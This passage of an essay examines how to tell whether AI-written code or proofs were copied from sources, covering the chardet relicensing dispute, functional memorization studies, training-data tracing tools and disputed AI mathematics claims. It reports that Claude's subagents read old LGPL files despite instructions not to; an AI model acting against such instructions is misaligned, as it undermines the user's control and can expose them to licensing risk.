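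Copydetect found a more substantial overlap in a table of encoding names, which, for example, replaces ASCII with Windows-1252. Blanchard says anyone would arrive at the same table independently. That may be true of some entries, but ASCII is compatible with many encodings, so choosing Windows-1252 is a convention. Claude's subagents, instances of the model that handle parts of a task, had also read the old file containing this table. A compatible replacement would have needed the table anyway.

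Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, relays a broader objection from the debate that anyone can tell a model to reimplement a program in a different style, and a similarity checker will then classify the result as entirely new. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, which would leave little similarity even though most people would agree that the new code derived from the old.

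The experiments by Moumoula and colleagues support this objection, since many of their rewrites had low similarity scores even though the agents had access to the original. They conclude that chardet's maximum, which Blanchard first reported as 1.29%, is consistent with either an independent program or a rewrite made with access to the original. However, the lowest average among their 54 redesigns was 1.8%, and a program's maximum can't be below its average, so every redesign had a higher maximum than chardet. By this measure, 7.0.0 is further from its predecessor than any redesign was from its original. This is only weak evidence for Blanchard, because most of those projects were applications built on machine-learning libraries, while chardet consists mainly of its own algorithms.

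### Source code in training and in the prompt

Claude could have drawn on old chardet code from its training data or from its context, which includes the prompt and any files an agent opens. Code in the training data affects the model's weights along with millions of other files, and the model can usually reproduce only parts of it. Code in the context is available word for word while the model writes, so copying from it is more likely, as Blanchard argues. Such copying is also easier to investigate because the session leaves a record.

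In the summary, Blanchard says that subagents read old source code in three sessions, despite instructions not to. The detailed log lists five sessions, and Blanchard asked for most of the files.

| Date | Old files read | Who chose to read them | What Claude took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 25, two sessions | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Era of each encoding |
| February 25 | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard | Character replacements, languages for each encoding |
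| February 26 | `__init__.py` | Claude, for a speed comparison that Blanchard requested | Names and types of parameters |
| February 27 | `universaldetector.py`, `__init__.py` | Claude's subagents | A threshold, encoding names, behaviour of parameters |

The last session matters most because the model read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`. Git blame attributes 510 of these lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim, but Blanchard acknowledges that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla. This is another sign that git blame can't trace a design. However, Blanchard had committed the new detection engine two days earlier, so this session can't have influenced the engine's first version. The log shows no access to the old files that did the main detection work.

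No such log exists for training. To find out what Claude remembered, Blanchard asked it to describe chardet's architecture without searching the web or running commands. Claude explained how the old code used one table to sort bytes into classes and another to move between states, and how it used character frequencies to choose between valid encodings. But it got the class hierarchy and a confidence formula wrong, left out several detectors, and invented names such as `ME_ONE` for states that are only numbers in the source.

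Blanchard takes the errors as a sign that Claude doesn't hold a reliable copy of the source. But the request was for a description, so it didn't test how much of the code Claude could write out. The invented names also show that Claude can recall how a mechanism works while changing the names. A search for shared wording is bad at detecting that kind of reuse.

Blanchard told Claude not to use LGPL code and expected this to reduce copying from memory but not rule it out. However, Colombo and others, in a study cited by Moumoula and colleagues, generated more than 70,000 Java method bodies with GPT-4 and found that explicitly asking it not to copy had no reliable effect. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, suggests that an AI can serve as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who reimplements it. A model trained on the original code is not neutral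 in that sense, even if it starts in an empty folder.

### The two designs

The architectures differ much more than renaming or reordering could explain. The old versions used many detectors called probers, most of them specific to an encoding or a language.

| Part | Old versions | 7.0.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall structure | Groups of probers run in parallel, and the most confident one wins | Twelve stages run in order, and each gives an answer or narrows the candidates |
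| Checking multi-byte text | Hand-written state tables, one byte at a time | Python's own decoder, followed by byte-pair statistics |
| Scoring single-byte text | Character pairs sorted into four levels of likelihood | Cosine similarity with 256 × 256 tables of byte pairs |
| Separating similar encodings | A fixed table and a special system for Hebrew, plus seven rules in 6.0.0 | Precomputed differences between encodings and a vote on character types |
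| Python code without language tables | About 8,700 lines in 5.2.0 and 10,600 in 6.0.0 | About 4,000 lines |

This is better evidence that 7.0.0 is not a direct translation than the similarity scores are. But the designs are similar at a more general level. Both look for a marker at the start of the text, check whether the bytes are valid in each encoding, and use frequencies to choose among the encodings that remain.

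Blanchard replies that other detectors use the same techniques, including Mozilla's newer chardetng, Google's Compact Encoding Detector and IBM's ICU. This is evidence that the techniques are standard, although ICU is not fully independent because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

The source code of these other detectors is also public, so Claude may have learned the new design from them, which would weaken a claim about its capability. Blanchard compared their architectures with chardet's but ran the similarity tools only on versions of chardet. Claude was also not the only designer, since Blanchard wrote the requirements and guided and reviewed the design.

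### How copyright law judges copied structure

Courts also have to judge copying that leaves little shared text. In the United States, they often use the abstraction-filtration-comparison test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 appeals court ruling. The test has three steps:

1. Abstraction: describe the original program at several levels, from individual lines of code up to its general purpose.
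2. Filtration: at each level, set aside what copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard idioms and anything that efficiency or outside constraints dictate.
3. Comparison: look for what remains of the original in the other program.

In *Altai*, the court held that a version rewritten by a separate team did not infringe. The court's test would probably exclude chardet's function names that other programs rely on, facts about encodings, and the common practice of checking validity before frequency. Blanchard argues that this leaves nothing protectable to compare. The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun, whom Blanchard cites, also sees the architecture as the main issue and conceded that a new licence could be legal if the architecture is truly new.

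Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, took a similar view in a discussion that Beasley (2026) started on a Fedora Linux mailing list. He was not persuaded that 7.0.0 is a copy or a derivative work. Meeker thinks that view is probably right under copyright law, but Blanchard notes that no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted reimplementation.

A legal finding of independence would not establish capability. Suppose a programmer translated A into C. Both functions select even numbers, square them and add them up, but the task dictates those steps, so filtration would remove them. A court could then find no infringement even though C came directly from A. In larger programs, filtration also removes general methods and efficient solutions, but a claim to have designed something "from scratch" is largely a claim to have found those. Conversely, a copied passage might infringe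 copyright while contributing almost nothing to how well a program works.

Hu and colleagues use a definition that focuses more on origin. Their benchmark counts a rewrite as derived if an agent worked from a description of the source, no matter how little of the code survives. By that standard, the history of the specification matters more than the final text, and Blanchard wrote the requirements for the chardet rewrite after working on the old code for more than a decade.

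### After the release

Blanchard changed the licence again on March 24, from MIT to 0BSD, which does not require attribution. Fontana had questioned the use of the MIT licence for code that may not be copyrightable because an AI wrote most of it. Beasley, who packages chardet for Fedora, said the distribution could stay on 6.0.0 for quite a while. In October, Blanchard still described the new versions as not derivative of the original code (*chardet 7.7.0*, 2026). Nobody else appears to have published a rerun of the JPlag and Copydetect comparisons on chardet itself.

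The library's performance is easier to establish than its independence. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), version 7.0.0 identified the encoding of 96.8% of 2,179 test files and ran 41 times as fast as 6.0.0. Users get that speed regardless of where the design came from. The accuracy test was contaminated, because some articles in the test files were also in the data used to build the library's language statistics. Version 7.4.0 removed the overlap, and accuracy still rose from 98.6% to 99.3%. That release also added training data and changed the scoring, so the increase doesn't show how much the overlap had helped.

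## Running the code and comparing with a model that never saw the source

A rewrite can change nearly all of a program's text without changing what the program does, so another way to look for reuse is to run both versions and compare the results. Meeus and colleagues do this to find functional memorization, in which a model reproduces the logic of a training example in code whose text differs from it. They count a training function as functionally memorized if three conditions hold:

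1. The model writes code that behaves like the training function.
2. The text of that code differs from the text of the training function.
3. A reference model, as similar as possible but not trained on the function, doesn't write equivalent code when given the same prompt.

Requiring different text excludes copies that string matching would already find. Requiring the reference model to fail is necessary because correct code for a common task behaves the same whoever wrote it, so matching behavior alone doesn't show copying.

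In one example, a function in the training data calculates sales commissions in three Bulgarian cities. The target model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 trained on this function, was prompted with only the function's opening line, which gives the name and parameters. It wrote code with essentially the same table of cities, sales thresholds and rates, but arranged the table differently and replaced a loop with a chain of conditions. The reference model wrote flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

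### Comparing results on a few inputs

The measure of similar behaviour is the share of test inputs on which two functions give the same result:

SIM(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

Here x is the training function, y is the model's version, and I₁ to I_N are the test inputs. Exec is the result of running a function on an input, and the bracket equals 1 if the two results match and 0 if they differ.

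The table applies this to three of the four small functions from the first section. A sums the squares of the even numbers in a list, C is a Rust translation of A, and D sums the cubes of the odd numbers.

| Input | A | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C agrees with A on all five inputs and scores 1. D agrees on two of the five and scores 0.4. Text similarity wrongly ranked D above C.

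But the score depends heavily on the inputs. All of these functions give the same output for the empty list, and D matches A on [−1, 1] because the two cubes cancel. If an evaluator tried only [], [−1, 1], [0], [0, 0] and [2], D would agree with A on four of the five and score 0.8. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a differing output is a concrete counterexample, while agreement on a sample doesn't establish agreement on untested inputs.

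Inputs can also be too demanding. A list containing only 5,000,000,000 makes C overflow its 64 bits, and adding it to the table would lower C's score to 5/6 (0.83). A second such input would lower it to 5/7 (0.71).

### How the test works on real code

Meeus and colleagues took functions of 10 to 50 lines from data used late in the training of four open models. A language model then picked out the functions that seemed to contain logic an owner would want to keep confidential, 7–10% of the sample. The researchers kept up to 5,000 of these from each dataset.

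The target and reference models received the opening line of each function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the description that often follows the opening line. Leaving it out makes the test much more informative. Given only `def total(numbers):`, a model would probably add up all the numbers, so writing A instead would suggest that it had seen A. If the prompt also described the function as summing the squares of the even numbers, any competent model would write something equivalent to A.

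Running the code is the hard part, because real functions call other code, read files and change objects. The researchers gave each function to a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. The agent built whatever each function needed to run, including stand-ins for databases and web services, and designed ten inputs without looking at the two models' versions. It then ran all three versions and recorded what each returned, printed and changed, and any errors. Two results count as the same only if all of these match.

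A comparison was valid if the training function ran without error on at least eight inputs, gave at least two different results, and executed at least 80% of its lines. A careless choice of ten inputs for A could meet these requirements and still give D a score of 0.8, so the test relies on the agent to choose well. Agents also don't fully agree with each other, as scores from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had a correlation of 0.79.

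The agent produced a valid comparison for about 90% of the functions (80% in Rust). When the same model wrote the inputs and setup code in advance, with one chance to correct the setup, it produced valid comparisons for only 12.8% of one set of Python functions. But the agent was slow, taking an average of 2.4 minutes per function on that set and 4.3 minutes in Rust. At that rate, a single agent would need more than eight days for 5,000 such Python functions.

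The researchers counted two functions as equivalent if they scored at least 0.8. This threshold allows for small differences, such as the model's commission function returning 0 for an unknown city where the original reports an error. They counted the text as different if its BLEU score, a measure of n-gram overlap, was below 0.75.

### How often models reproduced the logic

The share of filtered functions that met all three conditions varied by model and dataset. It was 1.0–3.4% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 0.7–2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.3–0.5% for two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The functions were selected for unusual logic, so these percentages don't measure how much of a model's everyday output is memorized.

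For the larger Olmo 3, text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions that text similarity flagged did not behave the same. In one of these, the target model copied almost word for word a function that looks up book ratings on Goodreads, with a BLEU score of 0.88. It replaced the secret access key in the original with a variable, so the two versions sent different requests and their functional similarity was 0. An audit that only ran the code would miss this copying.

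Some of the published examples are less confidential than intended. Meeus and colleagues told the filtering model to exclude coursework and solutions to Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles. But the commission rates come from a beginners' exercise at SoftUni, a Bulgarian programming school, and a Rust function that extracts password characters from hashes solves a 2016 Advent of Code puzzle. Many people have published solutions to such exercises, and the researchers found three close variants of the commission function in the same training data. The target model may have learned the rates from any of them.

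### Cheaper substitutes

Because agents are slow, the researchers also tested whether faster measures could predict the execution results. They used 4,510 Python functions, of which 89 had an equivalent in the target model's output. The table shows the share of those 89 that each kind of measure found when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the non-equivalent functions. A range covers several measures of one kind, or several prompts for one judge.

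| Measure | Equivalent functions found |
| --- | --- |
| Text similarity | 26–29% |
| Embeddings | 27–30% |
| Code structure, including CodeBLEU | 27–34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 45–60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 37–68% |

Text similarity did better here than one would expect from the 92.2% figure, mainly because the researchers could lower its threshold until it reached the 1% limit. Embeddings and measures of code structure, which should be less sensitive to changes in wording, did hardly any better than text similarity.

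The Rust password function shows why. CodeBLEU gave both versions 0.61, although the target model's version was correct on every input and the reference model's failed on all of them because it used outdated commands and returned the wrong values. A judge that reads the code can notice the wrong return values, and the Llama judge ranked the target's version higher with all three prompts.

Even the best judge would wrongly flag many functions in an audit. A false positive rate of 1% means about 44 wrong matches among the 4,421 non-equivalent functions, compared with about 61 correct ones, so more than four in ten flagged functions would be mistakes. The 68% detection rate also comes from a single dataset with only 89 equivalent functions, and its interval runs from 58% to 78%. The results for the other datasets cover only the Llama judge, whose best prompt found between 26% of the equivalent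 functions in Rust and 41% in Go. A judge is useful for choosing which functions to run, but an audit still needs to run them.

### With and without the source

Execution alone can't distinguish memory from skill, so the reference model has to show whether the target would have succeeded without the source. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the effect of a training example x as a difference between two averages:

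mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in the training data] − E[M(f, x) | x not in the training data]

M(f, x) is how well a model f performs on x, and E is the average over many models trained on different selections of data.

Suppose 80% of models trained on a function reproduce its behaviour, and 30% of models trained without it do too. Training on the function then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. A single pair of models can't show this number, because each model either succeeds or fails. In 56% of pairs, only the target model, which was trained on the function, succeeds. In 6%, only the reference model, which wasn't, succeeds. Both models have the same result in the other 38%. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on the memorization of private data, notes that the estimate from one pair is correct on average if both models have the same kind of training, but noisy.

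Meeus and colleagues compared each target model with one reference model, and the two had different training. For Olmo 3, the reference is a copy saved before the last stage of pretraining, and the target is the model after that stage, which added far more than the functions under study. The target solved 84 of the 164 Python exercises in HumanEval, and the reference solved 61. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the apparent memorization may therefore be due to the target being better at programming.

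Better programming ability is unlikely to explain a particular table of commission rates, but it is quite a good explanation for some of the other examples. These include a C function that identifies a credit card's brand from its first digits and a Go function that uses a standard algorithm to limit how often a program accepts requests. A more capable model could write either without having seen the original.

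The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference is due to chance. Of the C functions, 8.1% had an equivalent in the target's output and 6.3% in the reference's. Only the target succeeded in 3.4% of cases, so the reference alone must have succeeded in at least 1.6%, although it had trained on less data. The net gain from the last training stage was 1.8 points, and perhaps half of the 3.4% is ordinary variation between two versions of a model. The C functions were also in the earlier training data, so the reference had already seen them, and the comparison for C measures the effect of seeing them again.

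In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built cleaner pairs by training models of 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch. Both models in a pair trained on the same English text, but one model's training data also included inserted passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers chose at random which items to insert and how often, from once to 256 times, and deleted 7,540 documents that matched any of the items before inserting them. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training data and did not reduce the models' general abilities. A difference between the two models on an inserted item is therefore much easier to attribute to that item. However, the inserted material did not include programs.

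Deciding how much to delete is also hard. Liu and colleagues found that deleting only exact copies leaves near-copies behind, but deleting too much makes it hard to tell which missing text caused a difference in performance. Levine and colleagues trained a model on pre-1931 text alongside a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing. The older model's training data almost certainly contained no Python programs, but it also contained hardly anything else written since 1930, and its text came from scans. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. The twin's lead in programming therefore can't be attributed to source code alone.

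### Many versions of the same logic

Paraphrases in the training data seem closely connected with functional memorization. Meeus and colleagues searched the last-stage training data for semantic duplicates of their Python functions, meaning functions with very close embeddings but different wording. The data contained an average of 83 semantic duplicates for functions whose behaviour the larger Olmo 3 reproduced in different text, 55 for functions it reproduced nearly word for word, and 14 for the rest. Near-copies in wording were most common for functions reproduced nearly word for word, with an average of 4.8, compared with 0.9 for those reproduced in different text and 0.2 for the rest.

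The same contrast appeared in all five programming languages. The number of near-copies predicted whether the model would repeat a function's text, and the number of semantic duplicates predicted whether it would reproduce the function's behaviour with different text. The researchers suggest that seeing one piece of logic in many forms leads a model to store the logic rather than any particular text.

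That is plausible, but the comparison left out the reference model. The functions with many duplicates therefore include some that that model could also write. Conventional logic has many versions in a corpus and is easy for any capable model to produce, so part of the association could arise without memorization. The search also covered only duplicates in the same programming language, so a Rust function with a hundred Python equivalents would have counted as having none.

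*Hubble* gives more direct evidence about paraphrases, though only for prose. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of invented biographies instead of repeated copies. Given only a person's name, the larger of these models was better at supplying private details than a model trained on many exact copies, so variety seems to make facts easier to retrieve in a new context. But at this scale, training on paraphrased MMLU questions did not help the models answer the original questions.

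### Across languages and for whole programs

Meeus and colleagues compared each function only with output in the same programming language. An evaluator could look for translations by giving the model the opening line of A in Rust and testing whether it writes C. The text condition would then mean little because a translation always has different text, so the result would depend on execution and the reference model.

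*SLACC* (Mathew, Parnin and Stolee, 2020), an older tool, shows what the execution part requires. It grouped Java and Python functions by running them on up to 256 shared inputs. It limited input numbers to the range both languages can store, and tried function arguments in different orders because one programmer's division function may take the divisor first and another's may take it last. For A and C, this limit wouldn't prevent every overflow, because 5,000,000,000 fits in 64 bits but its square doesn't.

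SLACC found 32 groups that contained both languages, and nearly all its matches were correct. But *Cross-Language Code Search using Static and Dynamic Analyses* (2021) reports that SLACC misses many clones and runs slowly because it needs code that it can execute. Coding agents could probably reduce that problem, as they did for single-language tests, but they would still need rules for what counts as the same result. For example, Python and Rust report errors differently, so a test that requires identical error messages would reject correct translations.

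Literal translations can also change behaviour. The expression −1 % 2 evaluates to 1 in Python but to −1 in Rust, so if a programmer copied D's test for odd numbers into Rust symbol by symbol, the new function would skip negative odd numbers. In an execution test, this mismatch would count as evidence against equivalence, even though the translation caused it.

Whole programs present a more basic difficulty. The definition of the C language determines most of what a correct compiler must do, so two compilers written independently should agree on nearly every valid program, and their agreement shows only that both work. To find signs of a common source, an evaluator would have to look at behaviour that the language definition leaves open, such as the wording of error messages, or at unusual bugs that two teams would be unlikely to share. Even these comparisons would reveal little about whether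 the internal design was borrowed, because a programmer can copy a design without copying its bugs.

The reference model would also have to attempt the whole program, with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. An agent that can run tests and correct its mistakes may succeed in one attempt and fail in the next, so a fair comparison would need repeated runs of both models. Someone would also have to decide what to exclude from the reference model's training data. To test a claim that a model can design a compiler, the developer would have to remove every compiler, along with translations and detailed descriptions of them.

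### Why outsiders can't run the comparison

The tests on Olmo 3 were possible because its developers had published the training data and copies of the model saved at several stages of training. Companies with closed models publish neither. An outsider who has a suspected source and a model's output can still meet the first two conditions by running both programs and comparing their behaviour, but lacks a suitable reference model.

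An older model from the same company is a poor comparison, because newer models usually differ in size, data and training methods as well as in exposure to the source. A small model trained without the source is also a poor comparison, because its failure could be due to its size. The larger Olmo 3 reproduced functions 20–70% more often than the smaller one after training on the same data, and it is also better at programming.

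The developer of a closed model is in a much better position. It can test copies saved before and after the model trained on a particular collection of code, or leave that collection out of a training run and compare the result with the normal model. Retraining a leading model for this purpose would be extremely expensive, but comparing saved copies needs no new training if the developer kept them and recorded the training data used between them.

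## Tracing a result to its sources

An evaluator can also trace a finished answer back to its sources. If the training corpus is open, software can do this for short passages. Tracing an idea or a proof still depends largely on experts who know the literature.

### Word-for-word spans

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for exact matches between a model's answer and everything the model trained on. For the largest model it covered in 2025, a predecessor of Olmo 3, that meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes five steps:

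1. Find every passage of the answer that occurs word for word in the corpus, make it as long as possible, and stop at any full stop or line break.
2. Keep the least common passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The measure multiplies the frequencies of a passage's tokens, so it favours long passages with unusual words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
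5. Rank the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the answer.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted the corpus in advance. Their index, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", the entry "sat on the mat" would come just before "the cat sat on the mat". A search for "the cat ran" lands between these two entries, and the longest match must be the beginning of one of them, in this case "the cat". The tool therefore needs only one lookup per starting point in the answer, and it traces an answer of about 450 tokens in 4.5 seconds on average.

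*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a short biography of Celine Dion in which the tool matches spans such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" to the training data. A match like that is good evidence that the wording comes from existing biographies. When an OLMo model solved a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, the tool found one line of its calculation in the training data, showing that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. This match is less informative because many worked solutions in combinatorics could contain that line. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

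The tool has the usual weaknesses of string matching. Its rule about line breaks also weakens it on code, because no match can be longer than one line. If a model trained on function A from the first section and wrote the renamed copy B, the longest match would be `% 2 == 0:`, which appears in a vast number of files. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely include a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

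### Influence functions

Influence functions don't compare wording at all. They estimate how much a model's answer would change if a given document had counted for slightly more or less in training. Training a reference model without the document would give the exact answer, but that is impractical for more than a few documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this approximation:

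influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss on document x, and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of the answer. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, which records how fast something changes as each parameter rises. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in the parameters. A document gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable.

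Suppose a model has one parameter. Raising it increases the log probability of the answer at a rate of 2 and lowers the loss on the document at a rate of 3, so the gradients are 2 and −3. If H is 6, the influence is −2 × 1/6 × (−3) = 1. If moving the parameter raised the loss on the other data twice as much, H would be 12 and the influence would be 0.5.

In principle, this can detect sources that a text search misses. If training on Rust function C changes the same parameters that a model uses to write A in Python, C gets a positive score even though the two share almost no text. Ruis and colleagues cite Grosse and others, who found that larger models draw on documents with a more abstract connection to the answer than smaller models do.

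For a model with 7 billion parameters, however, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Ruis and colleagues therefore used an approximation that treats the model's layers as independent and ignores many of the parameters. They also needed a gradient for every document, so ranking the whole corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computing as pretraining. They instead used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, and 80 questions per model.

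The models were two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or a linear equation. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, and many of them used formulas or code to explain how to calculate a slope.

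Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying learned procedures rather than retrieving answers. Their results are evidence against the idea that a model looks up "21" when asked for (7 − 4) × 7. But a document that works through the same kind of problem with other numbers is close to what Spiesberger and colleagues call a semantic duplicate. The results are therefore compatible with quite shallow generalization, and they concern school mathematics, which is very different from designing a program.

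There is also little direct evidence that the scores are accurate for pretraining data. When the researchers removed influential documents from a finetuning dataset and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. The same check would be too expensive for pretraining. Another limitation is that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens would be only 0.25% of a trillion-token corpus, so ranking only the sample will usually miss a source that occurs once.

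### Experts looking for paraphrased ideas

In a 2024 study by Si and others, human experts rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals written by people. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 researchers in language technology to assume that AI-written documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on twelve topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were published showcase examples, four from the earlier study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers. For high scores, Gupta and Pruthi then asked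 the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers whether they agreed.

Seven documents kept a score of 5 and five kept a score of 4, together 24% of the total. Including cases in which the authors did not respond raises the figure to 36%. One of the showcased documents proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An existing paper already described the same method, calling it a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors confirmed the match. The reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the overlap.

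Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found the source in none of the 12 confirmed cases, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, found it in one. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o paraphrase 480 papers into proposals designed to avoid detection, then asked two language models to identify the plagiarism. The table gives the share they got right.

| Model | With the source paper | With an academic search engine | From memory |
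| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

Turnitin and OpenScholar detected none of the 36 paraphrased proposals. Finding the source paper is the hard part. If the models recognise plagiarism equally well whether they are given the source or have to search for it, the search found the source for about 58% of the proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. These figures come only from plagiarised proposals, so they don't show how often the models would wrongly flag an original one as plagiarised.

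The 24% is hard to interpret because the experts did not score any human proposals in the same way, and human researchers also reinvent existing methods. A reader who expects plagiarism may also see more of it. In four cases, the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. The study also can't show whether Claude remembered a paper from training or had just read it, because the proposal-writing procedure began by retrieving relevant papers.

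### Open problems and old papers

Solving an open problem is better evidence of a model's capability than rebuilding an existing program. The original program is a complete solution that the model may have seen in training, but an open problem should have no complete solution to copy. If none exists, the model must have contributed at least the missing part, and an evaluator doesn't need a reference model to establish that. The argument fails if a solution already exists and nobody involved knows of it.

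In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement. Finding papers that a specialist has missed is useful, but it is a different ability from proving theorems.

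AI systems have since solved problems that were really open, including one that Erdős posed in 1946 (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*). But parts of a solution can still come from existing work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results for its model Astra, and Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how mathematicians traced parts of two of them to earlier papers. One result improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller recognised its central argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. The other result gave the first known example of a group (a basic structure in algebra) that lacks a property called soficity. Its key step combined ideas from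 papers published in 2016 and 2019.

OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected the release. Francesco Fournier-Facio, one of the mathematicians who traced the soficity proof, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument creative and elementary. The combination of ideas was new and solved the problem, but the claim that the model had started from nothing was wrong.

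### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The same distinction comes up in a much more famous case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had found the proof in 88 hours. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed it, so the proof is correct wherever its ideas came from.

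Some of the ideas were public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct blowups under an outside force. Their method adds infinitely many ever finer layers to a flow, and the coarser layers amplify the finer ones (Tao 2026). By 2023 they had applied it to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the combined force was too irregular to meet the conditions of the Millennium Prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the remaining step was to make the force smooth, and two groups using AI appear to have done so.

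One group was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. In August, they used several companies' models to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and checked the proof in Lean. The other group, OpenAI, started work on September 1 after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

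Buckmaster's suspicion rests on the choice of method and on access to his drafts. He knew of almost nobody else trying to use a smooth force, so hearing that OpenAI's proof was "forced" was, in his words, "a bright red flag". Throughout the project, he and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says that when he asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them, OpenAI told him it did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. He adds that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he has called for an independent investigation.

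OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication. It says it gave separate groups of agents every version of the official problem. Other agents solved the Euler problem with no outside force on the fluid, which the pair had not done, and OpenAI passed that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed much to the mathematics. But OpenAI's staff steered the search by moving agents to the most promising problem and passing useful results between groups.

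The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says they differ significantly. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used entirely different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

The use of an outside force is weak evidence of a leak, because two of the four official versions of the problem include one. A similar construction would be stronger evidence, but it could also have come from the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may not have needed to remember those papers from training. The rumour could also have helped without revealing any mathematics, by persuading OpenAI that the problem was worth spending millions of dollars on computing.

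### Whether a user's prompts could have reached the model

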